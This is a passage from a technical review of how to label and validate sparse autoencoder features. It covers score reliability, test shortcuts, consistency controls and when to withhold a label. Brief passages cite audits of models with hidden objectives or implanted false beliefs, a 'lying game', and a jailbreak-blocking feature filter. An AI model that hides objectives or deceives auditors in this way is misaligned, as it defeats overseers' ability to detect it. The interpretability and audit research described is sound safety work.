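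The variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes between repetitions. In an invented example, the standard deviation is 0.2 between features and 0.1 between repeated scores of one feature. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If the standard deviation between features were only 0.05, the ICC would fall to 0.2, although each score would be as precise as before. A common convention treats values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

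| What changed (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most reliable score overall, with an ICC of 0.846 across explainers in Apertus. Fuzzing had poor reliability even when only the wording changed, so it seems to depend on phrasing as well as meaning. Some of the low reliability across corpora is expected, because a feature for legal language may behave differently on computer code. But reliability was also poor between the two collections of general text, where this explanation hardly applies.

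The values for simulation across draws are near zero, so the score from one draw barely predicts which features will score well on the next. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation and a detection score of 0.65, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that two explanations agree therefore can't replace repeating the scoring.

Some of this instability may be specific to the study. In Pythia, the average simulation score of all features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws, and the five averages in Apertus followed almost the same pattern. Independent random draws for hundreds of features are very unlikely to produce that, so something in the set-up probably shifted all the scores together. The ICC counts such a shift as unreliability, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing it would raise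 the ICC in Pythia only to about 0.1, which is still poor. The simulation prompt printed in the paper also has the simulator give one number per text instead of one per token, so the result may not hold for simulation as others use it.

When scores are this unreliable, the ten highest-scoring features are mostly those that happened to get easy texts, so the list changes between draws. In Pythia, two draws shared on average fewer than one of their top ten features for simulation, detection and purity, and between two and three for fuzzing. When only the wording of an explanation changed, about nine of detection's top ten stayed the same. A published top-ten list based on a single draw is therefore unlikely to be reproducible.

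Averages over many features can still be stable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's automatic interpretability test, a form of detection, five times on one autoencoder. The average score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be reliable. Errors in individual scores largely cancel in an average, but they don't when someone checks only one label.

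### A rule that never reads the label

A repeatable score can also mislead if the test items give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run typically has 20 firing and five non-firing examples.

In a firing example, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the example's maximum. In a non-firing example, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the firing examples, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens, which the software does not mark in the firing examples. Suppose three firing examples have two, three and four active tokens, and the software marks one, one and two of them respectively. It then marks three tokens in every non-firing example, so a rule that rejects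 any example with three marks classifies all the examples correctly.

On the real data, non-firing examples had an average of 3.6 marks and firing examples 1.9. The counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had originally scored the runs. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Chen gave it the number of marks in the non-firing examples. A version that estimated this number from the marks alone reached 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models. This version's result on 27 runs from a Gemma model was inconclusive. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by rerunning a fixed version of the software, which may differ from the version Neuronpedia used.

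Simulation has a similar problem. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 examples so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732. When Chen cut passages at random positions instead, the same prediction scored 0.003.

These shortcuts don't prove that the language models used them, or that published rankings of features and autoencoders are wrong. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that both kinds of example had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001, so it was evidently not counting marks. The other scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used position, since it accepted firing examples 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Chen could not test it on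 the rebuilt items because Google has retired it.

Using the commercial model Jev as the scorer, Chen ranked 49 features by simulation, once on the stored examples and once on passages cut at random positions. The rank correlation was 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that the shortcut had distorted the ranking. But in all 200 trials where Chen planted a shortcut, the same test missed it, so it could easily have missed a real one.

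In the study's simplest and most useful control, Chen shuffled the explanations among features. On the randomly cut passages, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. An open 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models must therefore have been using the explanations. Without such a comparison, a fuzzing score of 0.84 could mean that the label is good or that the items are easy.

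### The intruder test on Boltz-1

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tried intruder detection on Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structure. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the 20 common kinds of amino acid take the place of tokens. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was shown five stretches of 33 amino acids with some positions marked, and had to pick the one that did not come from the feature under test.

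Jedryszek and Crook sampled 150 features from one layer, 141 of which passed a preliminary screen, and ran 24 to 54 trials on each. A feature passed if the judge was right at least half of the time. A judge who guessed would pass at most one feature in a thousand, so guessing should produce less than one false pass among 141. Seventeen of the 141 passed (12 per cent). If the test had required only a result significantly better than chance (p < 0.05), 61 would have passed, with about seven expected from guessing alone.

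The pass rate depends on how often the sampled features fire. An earlier sample contained mostly features that fire often, and almost none of those were clearly interpretable. The researchers then chose features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, so the 12 per cent pass rate applies only to that band. They were also testing whether interpretability is linked to a feature returning after the autoencoder is retrained. They chose the band knowing that other tests had shown this link there, so the link looks stronger in their results than it would in a random sample.

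Passing the test mostly meant that a feature fired on one kind of amino acid. A simple rule that compared only the marked amino acids was right in 36.3 per cent of trials, slightly more than the judge's 34.3 per cent, and it passed 16 of the same 17 features. In the 150 trials where the intruder and the genuine passages had the same most common marked amino acid, the judge was right 15.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The test therefore gives little evidence that the judge recognised anything about a protein's structure or function.

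The researchers also found a fault in the test by running it on 20 features that they knew tracked single amino acids. The judge at first scored 17 per cent because its answers were limited to 16 tokens. With a limit of 512, it scored 97 per cent. Without these known features as positive controls, the researchers could have wrongly concluded that the autoencoder was uninterpretable.

The labels were tested separately, against a protein database and predicted structures. Each label named a kind of amino acid, and all but one also named a context. All 17 claims about amino acids held, but only 11 of the 16 claims about context did. One label that failed on context was "proline at structural boundaries". The feature fires on 86.5 per cent of all prolines and is no more likely to fire on those at boundaries, so "proline" would be a better label. A single score for the whole label would not have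 shown which part was wrong.

The language model that wrote the labels had seen database entries for some of the proteins, so Jedryszek and Crook repeated the test without those proteins, and no verdict changed. When they also removed every other protein that had supplied a candidate example, one feature had no firings left and another had two. Strictly separating the labelling data from the test data can leave no data for testing a rare feature.

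### Controls on the autoencoder itself

Even if a label passes all these tests, the network may not have learned the property it names. Two 2026 studies cited by Chen, one by Heap and colleagues and one by Korznikov and colleagues, found that autoencoders get close to their usual scores when the network under study has random weights, or when the autoencoder's feature directions are random. A network with random weights still receives the words of a text, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "coffee" even though the network has learned nothing about coffee. According to Jedryszek and Crook, earlier work also found hundreds of amino-acid features in a protein model with shuffled weights.

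These baselines undermine the claim that the network learned to represent coffee during training. The label "coffee" can still be true, since the feature may well fire on coffee and nothing else. To test the claim about training, a researcher could run the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights and see whether an equally good coffee feature appears. This objection applies most strongly to labels for single words.

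Another control is to retrain the autoencoder on the same data from a different random start (a new "seed") and see whether the feature returns. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should report this routinely. They pair the features of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and average the results:

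consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of a feature in one autoencoder, d′ᵢ is that of its partner in the other, and n is the number of pairs. In earlier work, sometimes as few as 30 per cent of features overlapped between runs. Song and colleagues reached an average similarity of about 0.80 with TopK autoencoders on language models. The two figures are on different scales, so they don't show how much consistency has improved. An average can also hide a poor match for the feature being labelled. If three pairs have similarities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.46, the average is 0.80, but the features in the third pair don't match closely.

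Whether a feature reappears also depends on how much data the autoencoder was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of features had a strict match in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on less data came close to the reference on reconstruction, and some had higher automatic interpretability scores. Good scores on these measures therefore don't indicate that a feature would reappear in an autoencoder trained on more data.

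One argument against demanding exact reproducibility is that two autoencoders can differ and both be right. Song and colleagues created artificial data from 80 known directions and trained autoencoders with 160 features. The features matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Because each autoencoder had twice as many features as there were true directions, it could represent the same direction in several good ways, and different runs learned different ones.

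Two runs may also find the same plane but divide it differently. If one run has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), no direction in one run has a similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the other, although both sets can represent exactly the same activity. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Gerasimov and colleagues suggesting that this is common. In that research, unstable features tended to lie in small groups of dimensions that did reappear between runs. However, these features carried little information for reconstruction or prediction, which weakens the case for labelling them.

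Five Boltz-1 features are the strongest example. Four are for zinc-binding sites, and one is for a histidine in a short sequence typical of certain enzymes. Their similarities with their partners in other runs were only 0.21 to 0.41, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have discarded all five, but the protein database supported their labels. The enzyme feature was 114 times as likely to fire on histidines in that sequence as on histidines in general. Jedryszek and Crook also looked for the same groups of dimensions in other runs and found no sign of them, so the low similarities probably don't come from runs dividing the same space differently.

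The reproducibility we demand should therefore depend on the claim. Someone who uses one fixed autoencoder to find zinc-binding sites needs the label to hold on new proteins, and retraining the autoencoder would add little. But a claim that zinc binding is one of the basic units of Boltz-1's computation requires the feature, or at least its group of dimensions, to reappear after retraining. Song and colleagues accept that a small project may have better uses for its computing budget than a second autoencoder, but say it should then report the missing check as a limitation.

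### A minimum check for one label

One researcher can test one label without training anything.

1. Write down the label, the firing threshold and the result that would count as failure.
2. Take 50 firing passages at random from documents that nobody used to train the autoencoder or write the label, with at most one passage per document. Include weak firings in proportion to their number.
3. Add 50 passages on which the feature does not fire. Half should be near misses and half random text.
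4. Cut all the passages to the same length at random positions, leaving enough context for the feature to fire as before. Remove any marks and shuffle the passages.
5. Ask a person or language model that has not seen the activations whether each passage fits the label. Repeat this with a label from an unrelated feature.
6. Find 50 more passages that have the named property, using a search or annotations instead of the feature, and count how many make it fire. This estimates recall.
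7. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new documents, and report both results along with the corpus, the threshold and the name of any language model used.

Suppose the judge marks 43 of the 50 firing passages as fitting the label, and five of the 50 others. The estimated precision is 86 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 93 per cent, and the balanced accuracy is 0.88. If the unrelated label fits six passages in each group, its balanced accuracy is 0.5, as it should be. If all five non-firing passages that fit the label are near misses, the label is probably a little too broad, and any narrower wording will need to be checked on new passages.

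## When to withhold a label

Sometimes every proposed label fails the check, or the feature fires too rarely to run the check. The researcher must then either publish the best guess or leave the feature unnamed. The better choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a wrong label would do.

### The decision rule

Suppose a right label is worth b, a wrong one costs c, and no label is worth zero. If the guess is right with probability p, publishing it is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when

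p > c/(b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 4, the threshold is 0.8. A guess that is 90 per cent likely to be right gains 0.5 on average, and one that is 70 per cent likely to be right loses 0.5.

"Right" needs a definition, such as a precision of at least 80 per cent on new data. The probability p is the chance that the label meets this standard, which is different from the label's precision. A label with a precision of 70 per cent on thousands of independent firings almost certainly fails the standard, so its p is close to zero.

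The rule comes from research on classifiers that may decline to answer. Chow described it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In its general form, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives, the threshold depends on the ratio

(cost of declining − cost of a right answer) / (cost of a wrong answer − cost of a right answer)

If these costs are 0, −b and c, the highest chance of error worth accepting is b/(b + c), which is equivalent to the threshold above. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where the cost of declining is 0.2 and the threshold is again 0.8. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for testing language models. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points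 for an error, or 4 points when t = 0.8.

The threshold varies because c depends on how people use the label. Someone browsing features sees each label next to the passages where the feature fires, and can notice a mistake within seconds. If c is 0.25 for this use, a guess is worth showing when it has more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. A safety auditor may have no such safeguard, and an auditor who trusted the "deception" labels in the lying game would have cleared a lying model. If c is 19 for an audit, the threshold is 95 per cent.

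A missing label can also harm an audit, but the rule counts that harm as zero. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) mentions a blind audit in which teams discovered a model's hidden objective by inspecting the features that fired. If leaving a feature unnamed does harm w, the threshold falls to (c − w)/(b + c), which is 0.7 when b = 1, c = 19 and w = 5. An auditor can therefore accept a less certain label when deciding where to look than when deciding that a model is safe. It is hard to say how large w usually is. Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on models they had trained with hidden quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, and found little valid signal.

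### Estimating the probability

Chow's rule assumes that p is known. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that the rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are only estimates. This matters for labels because a language model's "high confidence" is not a probability, and automatic scores for a single feature can change a lot when someone repeats the test.

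Testing a sample of labels on new data gives a better estimate. In an invented example, a researcher tests 50 labels that a language model gave with high confidence, and 45 pass. That is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 79 to 96 per cent, so the labels probably clear a threshold of 0.8. But suppose that 39 of the 40 labels naming words pass, and only 6 of the 10 naming mental states. The researcher should publish the word labels and withhold the mental-state labels until someone has tested each one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes setting a separate threshold for each class, a related remedy for errors in the probabilities.

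The estimate of p does not need to be exact, because the decision depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the testing effort on labels whose estimated p is close to the threshold.

A labeller needs the option to leave a feature unlabelled. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that if a blank answer scores the same as a wrong one, guessing is always the best strategy. An automatic labelling system that must return a phrase for every feature likewise encourages guessing. An option such as "Uncategorized" helps, especially if the instructions state how confident the labeller must be to give a label.

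### Grounds for withholding

Six findings justify withholding a label, though some of them rule out only one particular name.

- The feature has too few firings. A label with a precision of only 80 per cent will fit five out of five random firings about a third of the time. It takes 14 out of 14 to bring this below 5 per cent. Two of Jedryszek and Crook's protein features had too few firings left for a strict test.
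- The activity comes from one source. Swann and colleagues' chess feature fires most strongly in one particular office, so the office and the chess pieces are hard to separate. When Wang and colleagues had a language model classify features, they told it not to accept the coherence of a single document as an explanation.
- No property has adequate precision. The "climate change" feature in Llama Scope fires on almost every token, so no uncommon property could describe most of its firings.
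- The effect vanishes under conditioning. In the invented "shall" example, this rules out "legal text" but supports a narrower name.
- Two or more patterns have similar weight. In the feature that fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, naming one pattern would hide the others.
- The label fails on held-out data. Some of Jedryszek and Crook's protein labels failed only on the context they named, so a shorter label would have passed.

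### No evidence yet, or evidence of a mixture

A feature may be unnamed because there is too little evidence about it, or because good evidence shows that no single name fits. Suppose one feature fires four times, twice on chess and twice on tax law, and another fires 400 times, 200 on each. In both cases "chess" has an estimated precision of 50 per cent. For the first feature, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 93 per cent, so "chess" could still turn out to be a good label. For the second, the interval is 45 to 55 per cent, so neither name can meet a standard of 80 per cent.

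The first feature needs more data, but more data of the same kind won't help with the second. The second feature's record should list both patterns with their shares. The description "chess or tax law" may be accurate even though it names two properties. Before calling a feature a mixture, the researcher should check whether the patterns have something less obvious in common. For example, a feature that fires on "coffee" and "coffins" may be responding to the shared token "coff".

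Hendrickx and colleagues make a similar distinction between reasons for a classifier to decline to predict. In ambiguity rejection, the classifier can't recover the right answer for cases of that kind, for instance because two classes overlap, and more training data may not help. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike its training data. A feature that matches nothing on a list of names resembles the second kind, and adding names to the list may help.

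### How often features go unnamed

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a November 2026 study of image models, used a fixed rule to decide which features to leave unnamed. It sampled 128 features from each of five autoencoders in three settings, using the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. A feature got a name only if objects of one category, such as dogs, accounted for at least half of its total activation in a set of 500 images, and the same category did so again in another 500.

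| Result for 640 features per setting | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached half on the first images | 3 | 18 | 65 |
| Lost the name on the second images | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| Left unnamed | 637 (99.5%) | 629 (98.3%) | 590 (92.2%) |
| Median share of the best category | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Of the 86 names that passed on the first set of images, 22 failed on the second, so about a quarter would have been published in error without the second test. The remaining names were consistent across training runs. The study paired each feature with its closest match in the autoencoders from other runs, and the names agreed in 230 of the 231 pairs where both features had one. These pairs are not independent, since each feature appears in several of them.

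The list contained only object categories, so a median share of 8 to 10 per cent is as consistent with a missing category as with a mixture. It does not show that more than nine in ten of the features are meaningless.

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) used a different rule to separate "rich" features from "junk". They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on a small Llama model's activity while it processed jailbreak prompts, and kept the 473 features with an average activation above 0.005. They then measured how varied each feature's 100 strongest tokens were and how many were common function words. These measures produced two clusters, which largely matched GPT-4.1's labels for the features. They set aside the 339 junk features (72 per cent) and used the 134 rich ones in a filter to block harmful requests.

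A feature marked "junk" is unimportant for the filter, but it may still be possible to label. For example, one junk feature is well described as firing most strongly on the word "here" in "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario", a phrase that begins every prompt in the dataset. Rare features can also count as dead under the 0.005 cutoff, because a feature with an activation of 4 on one token in every 1,000 would average only 0.004.

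A "rich" feature does not necessarily have one clear meaning either, since every rich feature fired strongly on several categories of harmful prompt. Blocking a prompt whenever any rich feature fired strongly stopped 92.8 per cent of harmful prompts but also 91.2 per cent of harmless ones. The best rule, which required eight of these features to fire on the same token, stopped 78.8 per cent of harmful prompts and 21.6 per cent of harmless ones.

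The share of unnamed features depends heavily on the rule for withholding labels. It was 1 per cent when Ustaomeroglu and Qu used lists of tokens as labels, and 48 per cent when Kendiukhov matched Geneformer features to gene sets. A labeller can make the published labels more accurate by naming only the easiest features, so a report should give the number of features left unnamed along with the accuracy of the labels.

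### What to record instead

An unnamed feature still needs an entry, or the next researcher will repeat the same work. Consider again a corpus in which every mention of inflation comes with a percentage sign. An invented record for a feature that fires on those passages might be:

- Identity: layer 12, feature 2,318, with the model, autoencoder and corpus
- Observed firings: 41 firings in 38 news reports, all on sentences that give an inflation rate with a percentage sign
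- Rival names: "inflation" and "percentage sign", each true of all 41 firings
- Reason for withholding: no passage in the corpus separates the two names
- What would reopen the case: firing on at least 8 of 10 inflation reports that spell out "per cent" and on at most 1 of 10 sports reports with percentage signs, or the reverse

The description of the feature's firings should stay close to what the researcher saw. "Economic anxiety" would be another guess at the feature's meaning, and someone might copy it into a table as the feature's name. The condition for reopening the case is the most useful line, because the next person can use it to decide which 20 passages to write.

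### The case for labelling anyway

A feature browser can search the descriptions of unnamed features, so someone who types "inflation" would find the record above. Supporters of labelling every feature can argue that even a rough label helps people search, and it does when they would otherwise find nothing.

People can also search for a concept's features using example images instead of text. *ESSI* (2026) describes a method that trains classifiers on patches of images with and without the concept, and looks for the smallest set of features, up to 64, that reaches 95 per cent of the accuracy of a classifier using all of them. Accuracy is measured on held-out images. This method requires suitable examples, which someone who is just browsing may not have, but it can find a feature whose label is wrong. A search for "Italy" in the published labels, for example, would have missed Kantamneni and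 colleagues' Italy feature.

Another argument is that unnamed features drop out of later work, and there is good evidence for this. Before calculating correlations between features, Jiang and colleagues had a language model read only the labels and discard features that seemed to be about generic grammar or formatting. A feature without a label could not have passed this filter. The monitor that Ahmed and colleagues built to explain robot failures uses only named features. The plan for the image-model study itself included testing whether features with the same effect in two autoencoders also have the same name, but this comparison was abandoned because too few features had names.

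Guessing at names would not have made that comparison reliable, since agreement between unreliable names means little. A wrong label can also remove a feature from an analysis. For example, Jiang and colleagues' filter would discard a feature for sarcasm if it were labelled "punctuation". It is usually better to keep unnamed features in the analysis under their numbers and examine the ones that turn out to matter. Names are unnecessary for correlations and classifiers, but a monitor that has to explain its warnings in words needs them. Even there, a guessed name would make the explanations less reliable.

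One argument for withholding a label is that features that match no known category may be the real discoveries. Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for finding unknown concepts, but they call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand, even if it is familiar. One of their examples, from speeches in the US Congress, is criticism of Congress for inaction, which is easy to name once someone has noticed it.

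A forced choice from a fixed list of names would give a new kind of feature the name of its nearest familiar neighbour, and most people would then stop looking. The DAFI agent's feature for Italian words such as "nella", for example, could easily have kept the label "the". This is a good reason not to rely on fixed lists, but it doesn't justify guessing. Most unnamed features are probably not discoveries, because some are accidents of one training run and others have ordinary meanings that the list left out. An unnamed feature deserves more attention if it predicts something on new data or reappears in a second autoencoder.

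### Provisional labels

A compromise is to publish uncertain labels with a status that shows how far to trust them. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai and colleagues did this for 315 features they examined by hand, 45 from each of seven robot policies. They called a feature "rare-reactive" if it followed a stage of the task, such as grasping, but appeared in too few episodes to count as general. They called it "candidate-predictive" if it was correlated with later events but lacked good evidence about timing, and "uncertain" if it had no reliable interpretation. They also gave every feature a confidence score and a short rationale. Ninety of the 315 features (29 per cent) had one of these three statuses.

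Mai and colleagues then trained a classifier to sort the remaining features. They left the uncertain ones out of its training data, which kept doubtful labels from influencing the classifier but also meant it had no "uncertain" category. In the policy π0, 14 of the 45 features examined by hand were uncertain, yet the published shares of memorized, reactive and predictive features add up to 100 per cent. The researchers warn that these labels are probabilistic, and the hand-picked sample may have contained more difficult cases than usual. Still, the final table doesn't show that some features were hard to interpret.

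A status is therefore useful only if it stays attached to the label wherever the label goes. Four statuses would cover most cases:

| Status | When to use it | In a browser | In a safety audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The label passed on new data | Show the label | Use it within its tested scope |
| Provisional | The label is plausible but not yet confirmed | Show it with a question mark | Use it only to decide where to look |
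| Awaiting evidence | Too few firings or sources, or rival names that fit equally well | Show the observed firings | Refer to the feature by number |
| Mixture | Good evidence for several patterns | Show all the patterns | Refer to the feature by number |

For example, a label with a 0.6 probability of being right is above the browser's threshold of 0.2 but below the audit's threshold of 0.95. Marking it "provisional" lets the same database serve both uses.

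The researcher should also check whether labels were withheld sensibly. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a measure that compares the error rate among rejected cases with the rate among all cases. To apply it, the researcher keeps the best guess for every withheld label and later tests a sample of them. Suppose that 60 per cent of the withheld guesses are wrong, compared with 20 per cent of all guesses (invented figures). The rule is then withholding many bad labels, but also some good ones. If both rates were 20 per cent, the rule would do no better than withholding labels at random.
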